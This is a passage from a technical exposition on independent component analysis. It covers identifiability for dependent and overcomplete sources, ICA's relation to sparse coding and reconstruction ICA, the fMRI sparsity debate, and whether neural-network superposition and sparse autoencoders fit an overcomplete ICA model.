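With two sources and an even order, the cumulant of a projection reaches its maximum and minimum along different lines. Both lines are spanned by eigenvectors, and they are generally not perpendicular. Rotating either line onto the second axis gives the required zero, so at least two sets of axes fit. At odd orders, the maximum and minimum lie at opposite ends of one line. Some tensors then have only one real eigenvector, which determines the axes, but others have several and leave the axes ambiguous. Identifiability is therefore no longer generic at either even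 or odd orders.

Their theorem extends this to any number of sources by rotating only the affected pair. The extension is correct if the other sources are independent of the pair, but in general the rotation can make other zero cumulants non-zero. For example, if $\kappa_{123}$ is non-zero, rotating $s_1$ and $s_2$ makes $\kappa_{311}$ non-zero. For three nearly independent sources with small generic values of $\kappa_{123}$ and $\kappa_{211}$, no other set of axes fits, so the third-order cumulants still determine the matrix. With three or more sources, losing one condition removes the general guarantee but need not make a typical mixture ambiguous.

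The theorem also considers one cumulant tensor at a time and assumes that the entry in question is non-zero at every order. Ribot and colleagues give an example that violates this assumption, using the pair from the section on Gaussian sources, where $s_1$ is a standard Gaussian and $s_2 = (s_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$. The pair's fourth-order tensor has the required zeros, and the fourth cumulants are 0 and 12, so they determine the mixing matrix.

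### Non-negative sources that are active together

Topographic sources owe their pairwise mean independence to the random signs of the $\varepsilon_i$. If the $\varepsilon_i$ are non-negative instead, with means $\mu_i$, the covariance of two sources is

$$\mathrm{cov}(s_1,s_2) = \mathrm{cov}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\,\mu_1\mu_2,$$

which is positive whenever the scales are positively correlated. Subtracting the means of the sources does not change it. This matters for neural networks, where models of features usually assume non-negative strengths and related features may occur together.

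If two on-off sources are each active 10 percent of the time and are independent, they are active together 1 percent of the time. If they are instead active together 5 percent of the time, the expected value of $s_1$ is 0.5 when $s_2$ is active and 0.056 when it is not. Their correlation is 0.44, so they fail even the weakest assumption in the table.

If the two columns of $A$ are perpendicular and equally long, they are 116 degrees apart after whitening. As with noisy data, a method that returns perpendicular directions must then get at least one column wrong, here by at least 13 degrees. If the error is shared equally, each estimated column contains about 23 percent of the other.

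Someone who knew that the sources were on-off could still recover the columns from the data by reading them off the edges of a parallelogram, as with the uniform sources earlier. Independent subspace analysis can also help if the pair is independent of all the other sources, but it recovers only the plane spanned by the two columns.

### When ICA assumes too much

ICA can choose the wrong axes even when the sources are mean independent. For example, suppose two sources share one exponential scale $\sigma$ and have independent random signs, so that $s_1 = \pm\sigma$ and $s_2 = \pm\sigma$. Each source has a Laplace distribution with excess kurtosis 3. But all the data lie on the two diagonals, and the projection onto a diagonal has excess kurtosis 9. An algorithm that maximises kurtosis therefore returns the diagonals, which are 45 degrees from the source axes.

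Mesters and Zwiernik's simulations show this effect. They gave two sources a common random scale and drew 200 observations, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Their error measure is zero for perfect recovery and averages about 0.44 for a random rotation. When the distributions of the $\varepsilon_i$ had two well-separated peaks, which is close to the random-sign example, FastICA had an error of 0.66, worse than a random rotation. Their own fourth-order method had errors between 0.12 and 0.18. Topographic ICA did well for heavy-tailed $\varepsilon_i$ but had an error of 0.91 here. In larger experiments, more data did not reduce FastICA's error.

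However, the size of their method's advantage is doubtful. In one experiment the $\varepsilon_i$ were Gaussian, so rotating the sources did not change their distribution and no method could have recovered the axes. Their method still scored 0.29. A second set of experiments, as they describe it, used only sources of this kind, and their method scored between 0.21 and 0.27 while the ICA methods scored about 0.44. Since such data contain no information about the rotation, the lower scores must come from something else, perhaps where the search started or how the outputs were scaled.

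Ribot and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the two sources had different fourth cumulants. They mixed an independent pair with a dependent but pairwise mean independent pair in varying proportions and drew a million observations. The ICA methods found the correct axes only when the weight on the dependent pair was below about 0.6. A method that enforces only the zeros that pairwise mean independence implies found the axes at every weight.

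The cumulants of the fully dependent pair explain the failure. Its points lie in a diamond, $|z_1|+|z_2| \le 1$, with density proportional to $|z_2|$. After scaling to variance one, the excess kurtoses are $-0.14$ and $-1.41$, and $\kappa_{1122}$ is $-0.52$. The sum of squared kurtoses, the quantity ICA is designed to maximise, is 2.02 along the true axes and 2.76 after a rotation by 45 degrees. The true axes are a stationary point of this sum, so an ICA algorithm that starts nearby may stop there, but a better search would move away from them.

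Weaker assumptions make the search harder. Ribot and colleagues' method needed about $10^{d-2}$ random starts in $d$ dimensions, and with 25 starts it failed in five or more dimensions. They also applied it to electrical recordings of brain activity, reduced from 64 electrodes to five principal components. The entries that should have been zero under pairwise mean independence had size 0.09 relative to the whole fourth-order tensor, compared with 0.54 for the best ICA fit under full independence. A better fit is expected because pairwise mean independence sets only 20 of the 70 distinct entries to zero, while full independence sets 65. The true sources are unknown, so the comparison does not show which method came closer to them.

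### More sources than dimensions

Ribot and colleagues leave overcomplete mixtures as an open problem. Their proofs require the whitened columns of the mixing matrix to be perpendicular, which is true only in the square case.

The zero pattern is also much less informative when there are more sources than observations. With three sources and two microphones, pairwise mean independence leaves nine fourth-order source cumulants free, but there are only five observed cumulants to match. If the mixing matrix has columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, suitable values of the nine can reproduce any five observed values. The same is true with $(1,2)$ in place of $(1,1)$, so the fourth-order pattern alone cannot distinguish the two matrices. Any identifiability theorem for dependent sources in overcomplete mixtures would need stronger restrictions on the dependence or information from cumulants of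 several orders.

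## Is ICA with a super-Gaussian prior the same as sparse coding?

For a square mixture without noise, ICA with a Laplace prior and sparse coding minimise the same function of the mixing matrix, except for a log-determinant term that is zero when the matrix's columns are perpendicular unit vectors. With more sources than dimensions, sparse coding only approximates the ICA likelihood.

The first hint of a connection between ICA and sparse coding came from experiments on natural images. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a sparse coding algorithm that learned small, oriented patterns from these images. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained similar patterns with ICA. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, explained the resemblance by treating both methods as maximum likelihood estimation.

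### The likelihood and the L1 penalty

Suppose $x = As + \eta$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. The likelihood of a matrix $A$ is the probability density it gives to the data, which requires an integral over all possible source values:

$$p(x \mid A) = \int p(x \mid A, s)\,\prod_jp_j(s_j)\,ds.$$

If $A$ is square and invertible and there is no noise, only $s = A^{-1}x$ can produce the observation $x$. The integral then reduces to the prior density at that point, divided by the factor $|\det A|$ by which $A$ stretches volumes. For Laplace sources of variance one, maximising the average log-likelihood means minimising

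$$L_{\text{ICA}}(A) = \sqrt2\,E\lVert A^{-1}x\rVert_1 + \log|\det A|.$$

Sparse coding minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty, over both the matrix and the source values. With the penalty weight $\lambda = \sqrt2\,\sigma^2$ that a Laplace prior implies, dividing the objective by $\sigma^2$ gives

$$L_{\text{SC}}(A) = E\Big[\min_s\ \frac1{2\sigma^2}\lVert x-As\rVert_2^2 + \sqrt2\,\lVert s\rVert_1\Big].$$

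As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the penalty on any nonzero error goes to infinity, so the best $s$ approaches $A^{-1}x$. The remaining term is $\sqrt2\,E\lVert A^{-1}x\rVert_1$, the first term of the ICA objective.

The same framework covers Infomax, the ICA algorithm that Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1995. They derived it by maximising the information that a network's outputs carry about its inputs. Olshausen shows that its learning rule follows the gradient of the noiseless likelihood if the network's output function is the cumulative distribution function of the prior. The usual choice, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, therefore amounts to assuming logistic sources, which have an excess kurtosis of 1.2.

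### What a norm constraint leaves out

Sparse coding has no log-determinant term, so it has a trivial solution if $A$ is unconstrained. Scaling up $A$ shrinks the source values in proportion, which brings the penalty as close to zero as we like. In the ICA objective, the log-determinant grows with $A$ and prevents this. Sparse coding instead fixes the lengths of the columns of $A$, which Olshausen calls "rather ad hoc by comparison".

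If we whiten the data and require perpendicular unit columns, $|\det A| = 1$ and the two objectives are equal. Constraining only the columns' lengths is not enough, because the determinant also depends on the angles between them. In two dimensions, $|\det A|$ for unit columns is the sine of the angle between them. The log-determinant therefore lowers the ICA objective when columns are close together, and omitting it pushes them apart.

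We can calculate the size of this effect for two Laplace sources whose columns have length one and are 60 degrees apart. With exact expectations and no noise, the ICA objective has its minimum at the true columns. Sparse coding with unit columns has its minimum at columns about 72 degrees apart, so each one is off by about 6 degrees, and more data would not reduce this error.

The bias can disappear if the sources are often exactly zero. Suppose two independent sources with symmetric distributions are each active with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between their columns. A small error in the first source's column then gives the second source a false non-zero estimate whenever the first is active alone. Comparing this cost with the gain from pushing the columns apart shows that the true columns are a local minimum if

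$$|\rho| < 1-p.$$

Sources that are active 10 percent of the time satisfy this condition whenever their columns are more than 26 degrees apart. A Laplace source is almost never exactly zero, so it corresponds to $p = 1$ and cannot satisfy the condition at any angle. The bias for Laplace sources vanishes only when the columns are perpendicular. Minimizing the L1 penalty therefore recovers the columns more reliably for sources with exact zeros than for Laplace sources, even though the Laplace distribution is the justification for the penalty.

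### An integral and its highest point

In an overcomplete mixture, the likelihood integrates over all source vectors that could produce an observation, while sparse coding keeps only the most probable one. Olshausen justifies this by assuming the noise is small, so that the region around the maximum dominates the integral. This argument holds in the square case, but in the overcomplete case, even with zero noise, the source vectors that fit an observation form a line or a higher-dimensional set, and only the prior limits the spread along it.

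With Laplace sources and the earlier matrix with columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the integral of the prior density over the line of solutions for the observation $(2,2)$ is 0.91 times the highest density on that line. For $(3,2)$, the ratio is 1.27. The ratio depends on the observation as well as the matrix, so the matrix that gives the highest peak densities need not have the highest likelihood.

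Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, approximate the missing factor by fitting a Gaussian around the most probable source vector $\hat s$:

$$\log p(x\mid A) \approx \text{const} + \log p(\hat s) - \frac1{2\sigma^2}\lVert x-A\hat s\rVert_2^2 - \frac12\log\det H.$$

The matrix $H = A^{\mathsf T}A/\sigma^2 - \nabla\nabla\log p(\hat s)$ measures how sharply the posterior density falls off around $\hat s$. The last term, $-\tfrac12\log\det H$, corrects for the width of the posterior, and the terms before it are the sparse coding objective. In the square case with little noise, this correction becomes $-\log|\det A|$ plus a constant, which restores the log-determinant term of the ICA likelihood.

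A Laplace density has a sharp corner at zero and no curvature elsewhere, so $H$ would be singular in the overcomplete case. Lewicki and Sejnowski therefore round off the corner by replacing the sign function in the derivative of $\log p$ with a steep hyperbolic tangent. After further simplifications for low noise and many dimensions, the learning rule is

$$\Delta A \propto -A\,(z\hat s^{\mathsf T} + I), \qquad z_j = \frac{d}{ds_j}\log p_j(s_j)\Big|_{\hat s_j}.$$

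The learning rule needs no matrix inverse. For a square matrix, it resembles a standard ICA rule, and its average update is zero when the estimated sources are independent Laplace variables with variance one. In the overcomplete case, the algorithm must still solve an optimisation problem to find $\hat s$ for each observation.

In tests with three and four sources in two dimensions, the learned columns reached the correct directions, usually within 20 iterations of 200 observations each. Their lengths were less accurate, possibly because of the approximation. Recordings of one speaker, cut into segments of 64 samples, took 2.19 bits per sample to encode with 128 learned directions and 3.86 with a Fourier basis of the same size. The learned directions therefore fit speech better, but they aren't necessarily those of real sources.

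*Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) presents this approach as a generalisation of ICA. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) likewise name two extensions it makes to ICA, overcompleteness and explicit noise. The probabilistic model does generalise ICA, but sparse coding as most people use it drops the integral, and the identifiability theorems do not establish where the minimum of its objective lies.

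### Reconstruction ICA

In 2011 Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, connected the methods in another way. Their starting point is ICA on whitened data with an unmixing matrix $W$ that has $k$ perpendicular unit rows $w_j^{\mathsf T}$:

$$\min_W\ E\sum_{j=1}^kg(w_j^{\mathsf T}x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad WW^{\mathsf T} = I.$$

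The penalty $g(u) = \log\cosh(u)$ is a smooth version of the absolute value. If $k$ exceeds the dimension $d$, the rows cannot all be perpendicular. Reconstruction ICA (RICA) therefore replaces the constraint with a penalty for poor reconstruction:

$$\min_W\ \lambda\,E\lVert W^{\mathsf T}Wx-x\rVert_2^2 + E\sum_{j=1}^kg(w_j^{\mathsf T}x).$$

Two identities link the problems. For whitened data, $E[xx^{\mathsf T}] = I$, so the reconstruction error is

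$$E\lVert W^{\mathsf T}Wx-x\rVert_2^2 = \lVert W^{\mathsf T}W-I_d\rVert_F^2 = \lVert WW^{\mathsf T}-I_k\rVert_F^2 + d-k,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that we sum the squares of all entries. Good reconstruction and perpendicular unit rows are therefore the same goal up to a constant. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, RICA becomes ordinary ICA if $k \le d$.

RICA is also equivalent to a sparse autoencoder that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, a linear activation function, no biases and the same penalty. RICA is equivalent to sparse coding if we set the source estimates to $Wx$ instead of optimising them and ignore the constraint on the columns. Setting the estimates to $Wx$ makes inference linear, but the overcomplete case needs nonlinear inference because, as Olshausen and Field (1997) point out in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, sparse inference with overlapping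 columns cannot be purely linear.

Another weakness of the overcomplete version is that an L1 penalty can favor setting a row to zero. In two dimensions, perfect reconstruction requires the squared lengths of the rows to sum to 2. Three rows of equal length then have a total length of 2.45, while two perpendicular unit rows and a row of zeros have a total length of 2. If the mean absolute projection is about the same in all directions, the second arrangement therefore has a lower L1 penalty. Le and colleagues mention that rows can become zero in this way and add a constraint on row length to prevent it.

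In practice, RICA is fast and tolerates imperfect whitening. On 20,000 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, it took one hour to learn six times as many features as dimensions, while an earlier overcomplete ICA method took two days. RICA also learned clear patterns from both raw and approximately whitened patches, where ordinary ICA learned noisy ones.

### Independent but not sparse, sparse but not independent

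The link between ICA and sparse coding depends on the super-Gaussian prior. ICA in general needs only non-Gaussian sources, and the L1 penalty gives the wrong answer when the sources are sub-Gaussian. The table shows the mean absolute value of a projection of two independent, unit-variance sources after whitening.

| Sources | Along a source | Halfway between two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.707 | 0.750 |
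| Gaussian | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Uniform | 0.866 | 0.816 |

For uniform sources, a search for perpendicular directions with the smallest L1 norm ends 45 degrees from the true directions, the largest possible error. Maximum likelihood with a Laplace prior has the same objective here, so it fails in the same way. FastICA with the kurtosis rule finds the sources, and so does maximum likelihood with a suitable sub-Gaussian prior.

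The four points $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$ from the first section give the opposite case. Their coordinates are dependent, but only one is active at a time. Each point has an L1 norm of 1 in these coordinates and $\sqrt2$ after a rotation by 45 degrees, so sparse coding keeps the original axes. ICA returns the rotated axes, along which the coordinates are two independent coin flips. Both descriptions reproduce the distribution exactly, so we can't choose between them from the data alone. The choice depends on whether we believe the causes are independent or rarely active.

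The same example shows that a source can be zero half of the time without being super-Gaussian, since each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of $-1$. In general, a source that takes the values $\pm c$ with total probability $p$ and is otherwise zero has an excess kurtosis of $1/p - 3$, so it is super-Gaussian only if it is active less than a third of the time. Conversely, a Laplace source has an excess kurtosis of 3 but is active in every observation. High kurtosis in a neural network's activations therefore does not show that a feature is usually off.

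### Where the sparse autoencoder fits

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, list ICA, sparse coding and sparse autoencoders together as methods for extracting interpretable codes from neural representations. A typical SAE passes the output $z$ of the one-layer encoder described earlier through a linear decoder, $\hat x = Dz+c$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2$ together with a penalty on $z$ or a limit on its number of active entries. Each part has a counterpart in the mixture model:

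| Part of the SAE | Counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder $D$ | Mixing matrix $A$ | Training does not maximise the ICA likelihood |
| Encoder | Inference of the sources | One fixed function replaces a search for each input |
| Squared error | Gaussian noise | The error may contain missing features as well as noise |
| L1 penalty | Exponential prior on non-negative sources | Training uses one estimate of the sources, not an integral |
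| Top-$k$ rule | Prior that allows at most $k$ active sources | The sources are not independent |

The top-$k$ rule keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. If exactly $k$ of $m$ features are active and every set of $k$ is equally likely, the correlation between two features' activity is $-1/(m-1)$. For 24,576 features this is about $-0.00004$, so the dependence between any two is negligible. Fixing the number of active features is a stronger assumption. If features were independent and an average of 32 were active per token, the number would vary between tokens with a standard deviation of up to 5.7. A top-$k$ SAE with $k = 32$ would then have to omit features on some tokens and could add false ones on others.

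This training does not check whether the entries of $z$ are independent. An SAE can reach a low loss on dependent features, as sparse coding does on the four points, so a low loss is not evidence that the conditions of an ICA theorem hold. SAEs and ICA still have some overlap in practice. *ICA Lens* reports that the decoder directions of public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random directions, although the SAEs were not trained to make them so.

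### The dispute over brain imaging

Neuroscientists have argued about whether popular ICA algorithms find independent sources or sparse ones. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels. In spatial ICA, each voxel is one observation, each source is a map of activity across the brain, and each column of the mixing matrix is the time course of one map.

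In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that Infomax and FastICA succeed on fMRI data because they handle sparse maps well. They noted that small, separate regions are always nearly independent. Among 10,000 voxels, two active regions of 200 voxels each are independent if they share 4 voxels, so two regions that share none are nearly independent. Two regions of 5,000 voxels each would have to share 2,500 to be independent.

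Their fMRI test used recordings of people looking at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes. The categories activate overlapping patterns in the same part of the brain, which Daubechies and colleagues took as a clear violation of independence. On the original recordings, both algorithms found a single task-related map and did not separate the categories. The researchers then joined each category's blocks into a separate series, ran ICA on each series, and compared the maps from the two halves of the data.

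| Method | Correct category, all voxels | Correct category, without the most responsive voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 89% | 80% |
| FastICA | 82% | 73% |
| Original analysis, without ICA | 96% | 94% |

The maps clearly contained information about the categories. But each reorganised series had only one category, so this result doesn't show that ICA can separate the overlapping patterns.

Daubechies and colleagues simulated pairs of maps, each with an active box on a background. The values followed one logistic distribution inside the box and another outside. Infomax and FastICA separated small boxes even when the two maps were somewhat dependent. Both failed on medium and large boxes, and Infomax did so almost regardless of the boxes' positions, which determine whether the maps are independent. The researchers concluded that the algorithms' success depended on sparsity rather than independence.

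Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that box size had also changed the shape of the source distributions. A source consists of both the active region and the background. For medium and large boxes, its distribution has two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero, which poorly matches the standard settings of both algorithms.

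They repeated the simulation with independent sources that had the same individual distributions, using 100 random mixing matrices with ten runs each. They added a very large box and two other algorithms, Infomax with a sub-Gaussian setting and ICA-EBM, which adapts to many kinds of source. The table shows the average separation error, which ranges from 0 for perfect recovery to 1. They count values below 0.1 as good.

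| Box | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, standard | Infomax, sub-Gaussian | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Calhoun and colleagues also corrected an example in which Daubechies and colleagues had described two successfully separated sources as Gaussian. Each source was a mixture of two Gaussians with different variances, which gave it an excess kurtosis above 3.

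Calhoun and colleagues regard the very large boxes as direct evidence against the sparsity explanation, because these sources are the least sparse of the four when measured from the background level. This is not convincing. We can calculate from the simulation's distributions that the kurtosis peaks when the box covers about 95 percent of the map, so background values are then the rare ones. After ICA subtracts the mean, most values are fairly close to zero and a few are far away. Calhoun and colleagues themselves explain that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

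The large boxes are better evidence because their sources have two well-populated peaks and so are not sparse around any value. ICA-EBM still separates them almost perfectly. By Comon's theorem, independence and non-Gaussianity are enough if the algorithm can use them. Standard Infomax, which has a built-in super-Gaussian prior, fails on the same data. Daubechies and colleagues were therefore right that the default algorithms do not find every set of independent sources, but the cause is a mismatch between the sources and the prior, not a general bias of ICA towards sparsity.

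The reply doesn't test their other observation. Calhoun and colleagues used only independent sources in the new simulation, so it doesn't show how much dependence the algorithms tolerate when the maps are sparse.

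## Is superposition an overcomplete ICA model?

In the toy networks that introduced the superposition hypothesis, activations follow an overcomplete ICA model almost by construction. For a trained language model, most of ICA's assumptions are reasonable approximations, but independence is not, because properties of text occur together and some imply others.

### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of these directions, weighted by the features' strengths. This is $x = As$, with the strengths as sources and the directions as columns of $A$. In superposition, $A$ has more columns than rows.

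To see whether training produces such a representation, they drew feature strengths at random, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the vector of strengths $s$ to fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and is trained to reconstruct it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Ws + b)$. If the features are often active, the network represents only as many as the compressed vector has dimensions. If they are rarely active, it represents more, with some interference between them.

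In the simplest version, the features are independent and non-Gaussian, so Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem would determine the columns of $W$ if no two were collinear. But over a wide range of sparsity levels, training arranges the features in antipodal pairs, pointing in directions $w$ and $-w$. Such a pair contributes $w(s_1 - s_2)$ to the activation, which ICA treats as one source that takes both signs.

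The strengths may still be recoverable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses two independent on-off features stored as an antipodal pair in one dimension. A ReLU readout recovers one feature from the positive part of the activation and the other from the negative part, and fails only when both are active. If each feature is active 1 percent of the time, the ReLU readout explains 99 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains half.

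The toy networks also arrange features in triangles and pentagons. The triangle is the earlier example of three columns in a plane, where rotating all three together leaves the covariance and the fourth-order cumulants unchanged. Because the toy features are never negative, odd-order cumulants can help determine the rotation. Third-order cumulants are enough for a triangle, but a pentagon requires cumulants of at least order five. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of these results generalise to real networks.

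Trained SAEs also often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. This is weak evidence that the network stores antipodal features, because most SAEs allow only non-negative strengths and so need two directions to describe a single signed source.

### Linearity

A feature may be any nonlinear function of the input, but activations must be linear in the feature strengths. Klindt and colleagues tested this linearity by adding a vision network's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. Across ten examples, the similarity was well above baseline when they added activations ($p < 10^{-5}$) but not when they added raw pixels ($p \approx 0.88$). The test is small, and it shows that activations for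 whole objects add approximately, whereas the ICA theorem assumes an exact sum.

If an activation were only the sum of directions for the colours and shapes in a scene, a blue triangle with a red square would have the same activation as a blue square with a red triangle. A network that distinguishes the two scenes needs something more, such as a feature for "blue triangle". The representation would still be linear, but the new feature would depend on the features for "blue" and "triangle".

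Klindt and colleagues combine linearity with sparse coding in a three-step argument:

1. Identifiability theory shows that a network trained to classify objects represents the hidden variables behind its data up to a linear map.
2. If at most $K$ of $N$ variables are active at once, compressed sensing can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to $K\log(N/K)$.
3. Since nobody knows the true variables, interpretability scores test the result. This assumes that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of several.

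The first step relies on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which assumes that a particular process generates the data and that the network reaches the global minimum of its training loss. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also assumes as many hidden variables as dimensions, which excludes superposition, and Shi and colleagues repeat this caveat in their survey. Klindt and colleagues also note that the theorem's variables are dense and lie on a sphere, while the second step needs sparse ones.

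There is a gap between the first two steps because the theorem assumes equal dimensions, which makes the mixture square and rules out superposition. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect linearity when there is superposition, so the evidence for linearity has to come from experiments such as the additivity test.

### Features with more than one dimension

The ICA model gives each source one fixed direction, but some properties seem to need more than one. Shi and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent days, months and years as circles in two-dimensional planes. Swapping the activations in these planes between inputs changed the models' answers on two tasks, so the models use them. The interpretation of these circles is disputed, because correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can also form a circle.

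No rotation makes the two coordinates independent, as the earlier example of two sources on a circle showed. We could instead give each of the seven days its own feature, with seven directions in the plane. This fits $x = As$, but the features are dependent because no token can be both Monday and Tuesday. The directions are also hard to find from cumulants. If the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced, the cumulants up to order six stay the same when the plane rotates.

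### Features that exclude or imply one another

Mutual exclusion is only a small departure from independence when features are rare. Two features that are each active on 1 percent of tokens would be active together on 0.01 percent if they were independent. If they are never active together, their correlation is only $-0.01$. But if half of the tokens with one feature also have the other, the correlation is 0.49.

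Hierarchies are a common source of co-occurrence. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for tokens that start with the letter L and another for the token "lion". Suppose the first has direction $a$ and the second direction $b$. Leaving out all other features, the activation is then $a+b$ for "lion", $a$ for other tokens that start with L, and zero for the rest.

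The same activations can also be described using the direction $a+b$ for "lion" and the direction $a$ for all *other* L-words. If 1 percent of tokens start with L and a tenth of those are "lion", as might happen in a text about big cats, the original features have a correlation of 0.31. In the second description, the correlation is $-0.003$, so a method that looks for independent sources would select that description.

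Cumulants lead to the same result. When activity is rare, products of probabilities are negligible and the cumulants are nearly equal to the moments:

$$\mathcal K_k(x) \approx 0.009\,a^{\otimes k} + 0.001\,(a+b)^{\otimes k}.$$

Decomposing this tensor gives the columns $a$ and $a+b$, not $a$ and $b$. In general, ICA on rare, dependent features tends to find the patterns in which they occur.

SAEs do something similar, which researchers call feature absorption. The latent (dictionary entry) for the initial letter L does not activate on "lion" because using one specific latent is sparser than using two. Independence and sparsity therefore favour the same description here. If the network represents the initial letter as a separate property, both ICA and SAEs miss it.

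Since the theorems for dependent sources cover only square mixtures, nothing guarantees that the columns of an overcomplete one remain identifiable when features co-occur.

### Another corpus can have other sources

Whether features are independent depends on the corpus as well as the network. Suppose two features are each active on 20 percent of the tokens in scientific papers, independently of each other, and never in novels. In a corpus where one tenth of the tokens come from papers and the rest from novels, each feature is active on 2 percent of tokens. Both are active on 0.4 percent, ten times the 0.04 percent expected if they were independent across the whole corpus.

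A change of corpus can also change which directions ICA returns, even if the network and its features stay the same. For example, two signed features might have perpendicular directions. In one corpus, each is $+1$ or $-1$ independently of the other, and ICA correctly returns the two feature directions. In another, exactly one is active on each token and its sign is random. This is the four-point distribution from the first section, whose independent sources lie along the diagonals, so ICA correctly returns the diagonals instead.

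Some evidence suggests that the choice of data matters for SAEs too. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Makelov and colleagues, who built a reference dictionary from known attributes for one grammatical task in GPT-2 small. SAEs trained on text for that task came close to the reference in causal tests, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. The comparison is confounded because the general SAEs also received less tuning.

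### Non-Gaussian features, nearly Gaussian directions

Rare features are strongly non-Gaussian. A feature that is active with probability $p$ and always has the same strength has excess kurtosis

$$\frac1{p(1-p)} - 6,$$

which is about 95 for $p = 0.01$. Positive excess kurtosis may even be a reason for superposition. Shi and colleagues report that in a toy model studied by Scherlis and colleagues, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above the Gaussian value.

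But an algorithm measures kurtosis along directions in activation space, and each direction mixes many features. As in the analysis of FastICA, if each source has excess kurtosis $\kappa$, a projection $\sum_jq_js_j$ with variance one has excess kurtosis $\kappa\sum_jq_j^4$. An equal mixture of 1,000 features has $q_j^2 = 1/1000$, so its excess kurtosis is 0.095, compared with 95 for a single feature.

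In superposition, even the direction of a single feature is a mixture. Take 24,576 independent features of this kind with equal variance and random unit directions in 768 dimensions. Projecting an activation onto $a_1$ gives

$$a_1^{\mathsf T}x = s_1 + \sum_{j\neq1}(a_1^{\mathsf T}a_j)\,s_j.$$

Each squared inner product is about $1/768$, so the other features together contribute 32 times the variance of $s_1$. This leaves $s_1$ with $1/33$ of the total variance, so its contribution to the excess kurtosis shrinks by a factor of $33^2$, or about 1,100.

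| Direction | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| One feature on its own | 95 |
| Equal mixture of 1,000 features | 0.095 |
| Direction of one of the 24,576 features | 0.098 |
| Random direction in the same 768 dimensions | 0.012 |
| Direction of a feature with ten times the variance of the others | 5.4 |

A true direction still stands out from a random one by a factor of eight, but both are close to Gaussian, so finding the true one takes a lot of data. Each observation adds about $d^2/n$ to the sample fourth moment along its own direction (see the section on noise and sampling error), and this stays below 0.098 only with more than about 6 million tokens.

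The last row of the table is more encouraging, because dilution is much weaker for a feature with large variance, and features in a real network are unlikely to have equal variance. ICA should therefore find rare features with large variance first and may miss the many weak ones. But a nearly Gaussian direction may still belong to a very sparse feature.

### What square ICA returns

Standard ICA programs return at most as many components as there are dimensions. In the example above, they would return at most 768 components for 24,576 features, or one for every 32 features.

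The outputs $y = Wx = (WA)s$, where $W$ is square and invertible, cannot be independent either. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, independent outputs would require each non-Gaussian source to appear in only one of them. Each column of $WA$ would then have a single nonzero entry, and with more columns than rows, at least two columns of $A$ would be collinear. Antipodal pairs are the exception. If $2d$ toy features form $d$ such pairs with linearly independent directions, square ICA recovers every direction and merges each pair into one signed source.

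When no columns are collinear, the ICA solution is a compromise. Suppose three sources have the same variance and positive excess kurtosis, with columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the shorter $(0.35, 0.35)$. With exact cumulants, ICA based on squared kurtosis returns columns proportional to $(1.06, 0.06)$ and $(0.06, 1.06)$, each about 3 degrees from one of the two longer columns. The third source has no output of its own and supplies 10 percent of the variance of each of the two outputs.

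If the three columns are equally long and 120 degrees apart, as in the toy model's triangles, the kurtosis version of FastICA keeps whatever direction it started from. The program reports two components in both examples, so the number of components can't be used to infer the number of sources. A better check is whether the outputs are still dependent, although dependent features in a square mixture can also produce dependent outputs.

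### What the identifiability theorem would license

If an activation were an exact sum of independent, non-Gaussian features with no collinear directions, any two dictionaries that reproduced its distribution with such features would have the same directions. They would also have the same size, whereas an SAE's user chooses its dictionary size. As shown earlier, the directions and size would still be unique with Gaussian noise and, for a generic dictionary of 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, with one Gaussian feature.

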